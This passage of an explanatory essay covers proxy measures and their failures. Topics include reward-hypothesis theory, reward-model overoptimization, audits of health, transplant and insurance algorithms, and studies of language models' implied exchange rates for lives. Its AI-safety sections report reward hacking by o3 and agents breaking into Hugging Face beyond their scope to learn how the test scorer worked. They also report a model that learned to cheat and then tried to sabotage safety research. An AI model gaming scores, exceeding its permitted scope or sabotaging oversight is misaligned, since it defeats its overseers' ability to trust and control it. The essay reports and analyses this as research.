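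Adding the square roots of the scores gives a single number that does pick it, by 4 to 3.16. The example therefore shows a limit of weighted sums, not of all single-number scores. In Vamplew and colleagues' other, stronger example, safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. No single number can represent that ranking when both vary continuously. They add that a program trained only on a total has to start learning again when its users' priorities change, while one that tracks each good separately can adjust almost at once.

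Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the latest event can express that ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
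2. Transitivity: the ranking never goes in a circle, as Norcross assumed about harms.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prospect doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same event before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

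When all five hold, the value of a history is

value of an event and what follows = *r* + *γ* × value of what follows

where *r* is the reward for the event and *γ* is the factor in the fifth condition.

Each objection can now be matched to the condition it rejects. Ruth Chang argues that one career may be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another. Anyone who agrees rejects completeness, and may prefer to choose with a range of weights. Giving safety strict priority over speed violates continuity, because no chance of disaster is then small enough to accept for more speed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Bowling and colleagues discuss, for example, the task of taking different actions in two situations, where either action will do in the first as long as the second gets the other. This violates the fifth condition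 because the right action now depends on an earlier one, though a system that remembers its past actions can sometimes avoid the problem.

Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a company wants to maximise profit while keeping average emissions at or below 10 tonnes. Plan A earns £5 million and emits 10 tonnes. Plan B earns £10 million but emits 12 tonnes, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Plan C earns nothing and emits 6 tonnes. A coin flip between A and C averages £2.5 million and 8 tonnes, and a coin flip between B and C averages £5 million and 9 tonnes. Both gambles stay within the limit, so the one with B is better.

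People will disagree about whether this is a reason to give up such limits or to give up the condition, and the theorem doesn't resolve this. It also guarantees only that a suitable number exists. To find it, the designers would need to know how people rank whole histories, including everything that is hard to measure, which is the difficulty Yankelovich started with.

### What happens in trained models

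In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for nine tasks and trained programs on them. Skalse and colleagues report that in five of the tasks, improving the faulty reward led to worse results on the true one. Sometimes both rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed.

That same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton traced the whole curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then selected or trained a language model's answers to please the small ones. The small models' ratings kept going up, while the large model's ratings rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the best rating, the true gain followed

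gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. The team with ten units of effort follows the same pattern, doing best after it moves three units and ending up back at its starting value after six. Bigger proxies trained on more data did better, but the "truth" in this experiment was itself a model, so the curve may look different with real people.

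More recent measurements mostly count how often models cheat. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the scoring code. These rates don't measure how much the cheating reduced true value.

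### Acemoglu's "distorted intelligence"

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose research on rewards for enemy deaths in Colombia was discussed earlier with the history of Vietnam, blames recent AI failures on narrow measures. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, October 2026) argues that companies get cheating, overconfidence and flattery because they train their models to raise measures like user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Acemoglu also suspects that retraining a whole model for each new task distorts its behavior elsewhere, though he says nobody can know for sure.

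His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated that August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked. One agent noted that the break-in was outside its intended scope but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

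This fits the first part of Acemoglu's argument well. The agents had recognised the limit but still pursued the score. However, a single incident, like a single war, is weak evidence. To show that narrow measures were the cause, someone would have to train similar models on broader measures and repeat the test. The agent's remark about its peers also suggests that imitation played a part.

Some experimental evidence supports his suspicion about wider distortion. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research about 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.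 So a bad measure can distort a model's behavior well beyond the task, but the extent also depends on what the model learns about the cheating.

Acemoglu recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to well-defined fields such as legal work. A simpler measure usually leaves out more, so by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem it is safe only if the model can't affect what the measure omits. A narrow task alone doesn't ensure that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow task but left the environment where they were supposed to do it.

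### Which assumption each remedy changes

Using several measures makes the objective more complete. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using varied measures without combining them into one score, along with accounts from the people affected. They mention a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including the quality of work and mentoring. Several measures are harder to game at once, and Choi and colleagues found that they also reduce surrogation. But the theorem applies to any objective that omits at least one good, so a website that measures three of its four goods will still drain the fourth if it maximises the other three for long enough.

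So far, the machine has been free to reduce the omitted goods, but limits can prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine holds the omitted goods constant, and its objective values the measured goods correctly, every gain in its score is a real gain. For the team with ten units of effort, a rule that *y* must not fall below 5 stops it at the best point. Enforcing this rule requires measuring *y* at least roughly. A cap of 5 on *x* avoids the need to measure *y*, but the manager can set it only by already knowing where the peak is.

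Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider restricting what workers may do as a substitute for rewarding them. An employer who can't measure a clerk's work can forbid private business in office hours instead of paying a bonus. They also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Dividing jobs relaxes the assumption that both goods compete for the same person's attention, and it is perhaps the best argument for Acemoglu's specialised models.

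One option is to relax the assumption that the machine pushes its score as far as possible. The simplest way is to stop it early. Another is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a range of actions that people already trust and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth. If one in 10,000 of the trusted actions would cause a disaster, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most 1 in 1,000, even if they all fall in that tenth. A quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of maximising the score, and its guarantee is only as good as the original range of actions.

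If the objective doesn't have to stay fixed, the person can ask the machine at each stage to raise whichever goods matter most at the margin. For the team, another unit of *x* is worth about 0.35 at the start and another unit of *y* about 0.18, so the manager should ask for more *x*. At 5 units each, both are worth about 0.22, and she should stop. She has to judge which good is more urgent, but she doesn't need an exact figure for either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a related guarantee for rewards that people correct as they go. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than the starting policy.

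Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee has two further conditions. First, the machine must not waste resources. If it destroys a great deal of *y* for a tiny gain in *x*, it can do harm before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Second, it must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after it ended.

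## Audits of automated decision systems

Automated decision systems typically predict one quantity for each person, and officials, doctors or insurers use the prediction to decide who gets what. A patient who misses out on medical care because software ranked her too low usually doesn't know she was ranked, so somebody else has to look for the harm. To find out what the prediction leaves out, an auditor has to compare it with something the system wasn't built to predict, but outsiders rarely get the data to do that.

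### Extra care for the patients who will cost most

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses more appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used tool. They had the tool's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

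The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Judged by its own objective, the software treated the two groups alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. The researchers then ran the same check on illness. In their sense, a score *R* is unbiased for an outcome *Y* if

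average *Y* of white patients with score *R* = average *Y* of Black patients with score *R*

This was roughly true when *Y* was cost, but false when *Y* was the number of active chronic conditions. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

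Both results can hold because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. If, to use invented figures, it spent $3,000 a year per condition on white patients and $2,400 on Black patients, a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would both cost $12,000 and get the same score. More accurate cost predictions would not help, because the costs themselves differ between equally ill patients.

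All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' own biases also reduce the care Black patients receive.

### Changing what the software predicts

The researchers first simulated a perfect correction by replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

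The often-quoted 46.5% is better read as a measure of the problem than as a forecast, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software knows in advance. A more realistic test trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
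|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might still have thought the choice of target hardly mattered, because each model did fairly well at finding all three kinds of patient.

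The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The corrected version still gives each patient a single score, so the fault was in choosing the wrong measure, not in using only one. A program with limited places has to rank patients somehow. There were some grounds for choosing cost, because one aim of these programs is to save money, and insurance claims record costs precisely, while health has no single precise measure. Starting with what is easy to measure, as this choice did, is the first step in Yankelovich's slide.

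The new target is also a proxy. The program is supposed to help the patients who will benefit most, and everyone involved assumed that those are the sickest. But someone with six conditions may be too sick to benefit from an extra nurse's visit, while someone with three may need only a reminder to take her pills. To test the assumption, a hospital would have to offer places to some eligible patients at random and compare their results with those of the rest.

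### Whether doctors corrected the score

The software didn't make the final decision, so doctors had a chance to overrule it. About 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

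The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all the chronic conditions in the sample. Enrolling the same number of people strictly by predicted cost would have covered 4.7%, and enrolling them by predicted health would have covered 7.6%. Even a formula that predicted cost, the wrong target, would therefore have covered more illness than the hospital's actual process did. This resembles what Dawes found about expert judgement, though enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and the clinic a patient attended, not just on doctors. The audit didn't include a hospital without the software, so it can't show whom doctors would have chosen on their own.

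A doctor can't easily notice this kind of error because she sees one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had tested it. Researchers later checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors could ignore an alert, but they couldn't count the cases the system missed.

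### Cost prediction since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that the manufacturer would use the new target in a later version, but published research doesn't establish what hospitals now use. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that organisations still often use cost data to identify high-risk patients.

Developers now look for racial bias more often, although some of their checks would have missed the bias in the 2019 software. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* presents a model for Medicaid patients. Its developers compared predicted with actual costs in each racial group, a test that the 2019 software passed. They also checked how accurately the model predicted emergency visits and hospital stays in each group, which is more informative but still measures care received instead of care needed.

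The original finding has held up. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two simple models that differ only in whether they predict cost or the number of conditions. The choice of target accounted for a gap of about 0.47 chronic conditions in a group of patients who averaged 1.35.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and argues that when the target is a faulty proxy, adding an input can make decisions worse. For example, a patient's address may affect how easily she can see a specialist, and therefore her costs, without affecting how ill she is. Adding the address would then improve the prediction of cost but make the ranking by need less fair.

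### Livers and the five-year limit

Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients in order of a score. According to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, it previously offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need.

NHS Blood and Transplant, or NHSBT, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the difference between two estimates of survival over five years, one with a particular donor's liver and one on the waiting list. If *S*₁(*t*) is the patient's chance of being alive after *t* years with the transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) is her chance without it, the score is in effect

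benefit = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

which is the extra time she can expect to live within the next five years. Whatever happens in year six or later counts for nothing.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a liver transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 38 more years and the older patient 11.5. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains three years and the older patient gains four and a half, so the older patient gets the liver.

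*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) modelled the UK's liver allocation scores using data on patients whom an Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. By the usual measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. But the scheme's formulas predicted that the older group would live about 260 days without a transplant and the younger group about 860. With a transplant, both groups were expected to live roughly 1,570 of the 1,826 days in five years, so the estimated benefit was about twice as large for the older patients.

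The time limit explains only part of this. If the two groups had the same prospects without a transplant, they would tie, because the limit only leaves out the younger patients' later years. The older patients move ahead because the formula predicts that they will die much sooner on the waiting list. That prediction may be partly right, but it may also reflect gaps in the data, since a young patient who deteriorates often gets a transplant quickly, so nobody observes how long she would have survived without it.

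A somewhat longer limit might not help younger patients either. In the example, a ten-year limit would give the 30-year-old a benefit of eight years and the 65-year-old nine and a half. The younger patient would benefit more only if the limit were longer than 13.5 years. Predictions that far ahead are unreliable, but that is a reason to treat the value of later years as uncertain rather than zero.

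There is a good case for the scheme. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018 and that the death rate evened out across ages, so doctors had not been protecting everybody equally under the older arrangement. But counting deaths on the list also leaves out what happens decades later, so it can't show whether the scheme produces more years of life overall.

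Some people would defend the result even if it produces fewer years of life. John Harris wanted health services to count people rather than years, and on his view a 65-year-old who will die within months has at least as strong a claim as a 30-year-old who can wait. That argument can't justify a scheme meant to maximise the years of life gained, because such a scheme needs a reason to count only the first five.

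In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues also argued that patients and doctors should be able to understand the basis for allocation decisions. NHSBT has since published work on updating the survival formulas. The original formulas used reference patients who had joined the list in 2006 and 2009, and NHSBT's results show how patients' scores would change with a different reference year. Newer data could correct the predictions about young patients, but the update still defines the score over five years.

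The fault here looks like an incomplete measure, made worse by doubtful predictions. Doctors have less say than before, since they can turn down a liver offered to their patient but can't give it to someone else on their own list, though they still choose the recipient for some livers outside the scheme. Restoring their control over the rest would help a young patient only if her doctor favored her, and it might bring back the uneven death rates.

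### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that covers older Americans in place of the government's own scheme. In 2020 UnitedHealth Group, the largest seller of these plans, bought naviHealth. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates what care a patient will need after leaving hospital and for how long. The families of two plan members who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

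The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' main allegation, that the companies used nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs have not yet proved this, and UnitedHealth denies it. A company spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool only helps to inform families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

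According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed the company's managers setting employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the software projected.

Such a goal could do harm even if the projections were excellent. Suppose ten similar patients need an average of 17 days of care, with five needing 14 days and five needing 20. The software correctly projects the average for each patient. An employee who has to keep every stay within 1% of that projection, or about four hours, sends five patients home three days early and keeps the other five three days too long. If the goal applied only to the average across her patients, she could meet it while letting individual stays vary. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the goal applied to each stay or to the average.

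The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't an error rate for all denials.

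A random sample of denials is a much better guide to the error rate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department had doctors review a sample of 2019 denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers, and reported that 13% of the refused requests for approval had met Medicare's rules. The figure covers all kinds of care and many insurers, so it doesn't measure nH Predict's performance, but it shows that an auditor could estimate the error rate without waiting for patients to complain.

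A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The company was automating parts of its reviews during those years, and these figures come closest to a comparison with earlier human decisions. They don't show that the software caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong.

The case is still some way from trial. In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, siding wholly or partly with the plaintiffs on six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company got an extension to 29 April, partly because some of the records went back almost nine years.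 In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action to 14 September. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the main fault was that people were no longer free to overrule the projection. An estimate of 17 days is useful for planning, but it becomes dangerous when employees are judged on matching it, much as a colonel's promotion in Vietnam depended on his body count. Medicare has since told insurers that they may use software to help estimate a stay, but must base any decision to end coverage on the individual patient's condition.

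### Reported limits on civilian deaths in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army was said to use to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report, Abraham's *Lavender*, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Common Dreams, two of them said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant the system had marked. For some senior commanders, the army reportedly allowed more than 100 civilian deaths.

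Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. The army described its systems as tools for organising intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, also reported that officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but said it obeyed the law. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, but the court's public summary doesn't mention these limits.

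If the reports are right, officers did count civilian deaths, but a fixed limit is a crude way to count them. A strike expected to kill no civilians and one expected to kill 19 both pass, so an officer who only checks the limit has no reason to wait until the target's family has left the house. The limit also depends on identifying the target correctly. The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, and in those cases everyone killed could be a civilian.

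Human checks were reportedly too short to catch many such errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites claims that they lasted under a minute, and suggests that pressure to approve large numbers of targets was one likely reason. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. People, not software, raised that limit to 20, as +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also argues, and a more accurate system would not have lowered it. Nobody has published comparable error rates for the targets that officers used to choose by hand, so it's impossible to tell whether Lavender made more mistakes per target or only produced many more targets.

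### Harms that nobody recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap in health using the hospital's records of patients' diagnoses. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so diagnoses understate illness among people with less access to care, though less than costs do. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes don't know they have it, compared with 16% of those with insurance, so medical records would miss a larger share of the uninsured cases. If Black patients also go undiagnosed more often, the real gap in health was wider than the one the 2019 audit found.

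Patients can also be ill long before their records begin, and an audit that starts with the first visit would miss those years. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) estimates that Black patients first see a doctor for heart failure when the disease is the equivalent of 3.0 years more advanced than in white patients. For Asian patients the figure is 3.8 years. Converting severity into years assumes that every patient's disease progresses at the average rate, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

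An audit may leave out small groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) tests a score for the risk of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The data had six racial and ethnic groups, but the researchers excluded two (Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and people of more than one race) because they had no accurate figures for how common the disease was in either. They disclosed the omission, and including bad figures might have been worse, but a reader who sees similar results for four groups could easily forget the other two.

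Audits of any kind are also scarce. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, searched 11,500 references and found 58 studies that met its criteria. Companies rarely let outsiders see what their software predicts, and hospitals can't publish patients' records. Obermeyer and colleagues could release only an artificial dataset that imitates the one they used.

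Researchers can sometimes correct for what the records miss. In the diabetes example, they adjusted the model to account for uninsured people being less likely to be diagnosed, and it better predicted who had the disease. The adjustment required knowing how many people had undiagnosed diabetes, a figure that exists only because someone tested people without a diagnosis.

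## Tests of language models: the rates at which they trade lives

Engineers built the 2019 hospital software to predict cost, so Obermeyer and colleagues knew which number to question. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain no stated price for a life, but researchers can infer the rates at which a model trades lives. They make it choose between outcomes thousands of times, then calculate which rates would produce those choices. In this research, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks it more often, regardless of what happens inside the model.

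### From forced choices to a rate

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues showed models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes because models sometimes favor one letter over the other.

They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that outcome. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so each utility is a bell curve with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

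P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

where Φ is the standard formula that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's answers, and the researchers test them on choices they had held back.

To compare nationalities, they used outcomes with different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve to the utilities:

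utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of one life, and *a* shows how much the model responds to the number of lives. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the utility of *N* lives is 0.5 × ln(*N*) + 1 in country P and 0.5 × ln(*N*) in country Q. One life in P has a utility of 1. Lives in Q reach the same utility when ln(*N*) is 2, which makes *N* about 7.4. These curves therefore imply that the model trades about 7.4 lives in Q for one in P, a rate calculated without asking the model about 7.4 people.

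That rate depends on *a* as much as on the gap between the countries. If *a* were 1 for both curves, the same gap would give a rate of only 2.7. A model that favors one nationality only slightly can therefore have an extreme rate if, like the donors in Maier's experiment, it barely responds to the number of people.

The rate also changes with the number of lives if the curves have different slopes. If *a* were 0.6 for country Q and still 0.5 for P, one life in P would equal 5.3 in Q, but 1,000 lives in P would equal only about 1,670 in Q.

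### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, ranging from an asteroid impact to receiving a kayak. The best-known rates are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which traded roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When the researchers measured well-being in quality-adjusted life years, GPT-4o ranked its own above a middle-class American's.

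Larger models made more coherent choices. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately as models grew.

Some of this structure comes from the test itself. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of one), its rule for picking the token is identical to a standard economic model of choice. Any such answer therefore comes with something like a utility for "A" and for "B". But the format doesn't guarantee that an outcome ranks consistently when researchers pair it with different alternatives. The fact that larger models rarely show circular preferences is therefore a real finding about them, and it rules out random answers.

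### The option to be neutral

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) again asked GPT-4o to compare countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favored some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in every comparison. Khan and colleagues concluded that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

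They found similar instability in an opinion survey of five models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries.

GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it treats lives equally, because OpenAI may have trained it to give them. Some real decisions also don't allow "No preference", such as when a hospital has only one liver to transplant. But a ranking from forced choices doesn't prove that the model treats lives unequally. A person who thinks all lives are equal might always name the poorer country when she has to pick one, and her answers would look like a firm ranking of nationalities.

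Unequal numbers of people can separate these cases, because a tie-breaking habit can't explain saving one person instead of five. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers, so their rates are harder to dismiss. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, and they acknowledge this difference.

Mazeika and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that the order of the options can affect a model's choice. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. The researchers interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the two orders seems a reasonable way to treat close cases. It turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averages predict other choices better.

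Their robustness checks are less reassuring. Utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions, changed the wording and labels, or put software logs before the question. But the outcomes differ as much as an asteroid impact and a kayak, so the correlation can stay high even if the order of nationalities changes. Mazeika has also said in an online discussion that the rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, so the most shocking figures may describe answers given without reasoning.

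### Newer models and other contexts

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger arctotherium (2025) ran the published code on models available that October. The post is partisan in tone and nobody has reviewed it, but it shows how much the results vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked countries much as GPT-4o had. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the highest-ranked nationality only 33% above the lowest. GPT-5 valued nationalities almost identically, though it was tested on deaths instead of cures.

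Most of the models valued white people's lives below those of other races, but this also depended on which outcome was used. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people far less than other groups when the outcome was a cure for terminal illness, and about half as much as other groups when it was quality-adjusted life years. When the outcome was deaths, it ranked Middle Eastern people below white people, though many of its answers were unusable.

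All these runs used answers without reasoning, because arctotherium estimated that reasoning would cost about 100 times as much. Studying snap answers because they are cheaper to measure is the first step of Yankelovich's slide.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices among 50 outcomes and let them reason. The choices came either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for money against lives it was 1.89 times.

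The differences could change decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when it had no context.

Trhlik and colleagues calculate their rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. These rates aren't numbers of lives, so they don't directly correct the figure of 10 Americans for one Japanese person. Rates measured in lives could be even less stable. In the invented example, the rate would rise from 7.4 to about 20 if a change of context widened the gap between P and Q from 1 to 1.5.

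### Dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compares language models' choices with people's in dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In that online experiment, people from more than 200 countries decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers translated the dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models on them, varying features such as the age, sex, social status and number of people at risk.

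People in the original experiment tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in many East Asian countries. The models matched human answers much more closely in some languages than in others, so testing a model only in English is a poor way to predict its answers in other languages.

The design is strong because it varies the victims systematically and has a very large human sample for comparison. But it doesn't cover nationality or religion, so it can't show whether people share GPT-4o's rates.

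The Moral Machine forced people to choose, too. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating everyone equally, and most preferred it. GPT-4o reacted to a neutral option in much the same way, so its change of answer is weak evidence that models differ from people in this respect, though it is still a good reason to distrust the forced ranking.

### Whether the rates affect advice or action

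Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes included political policies and saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions, and of animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum account of the experiment, the models again valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

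The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

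| Difference between the two prompts | First version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

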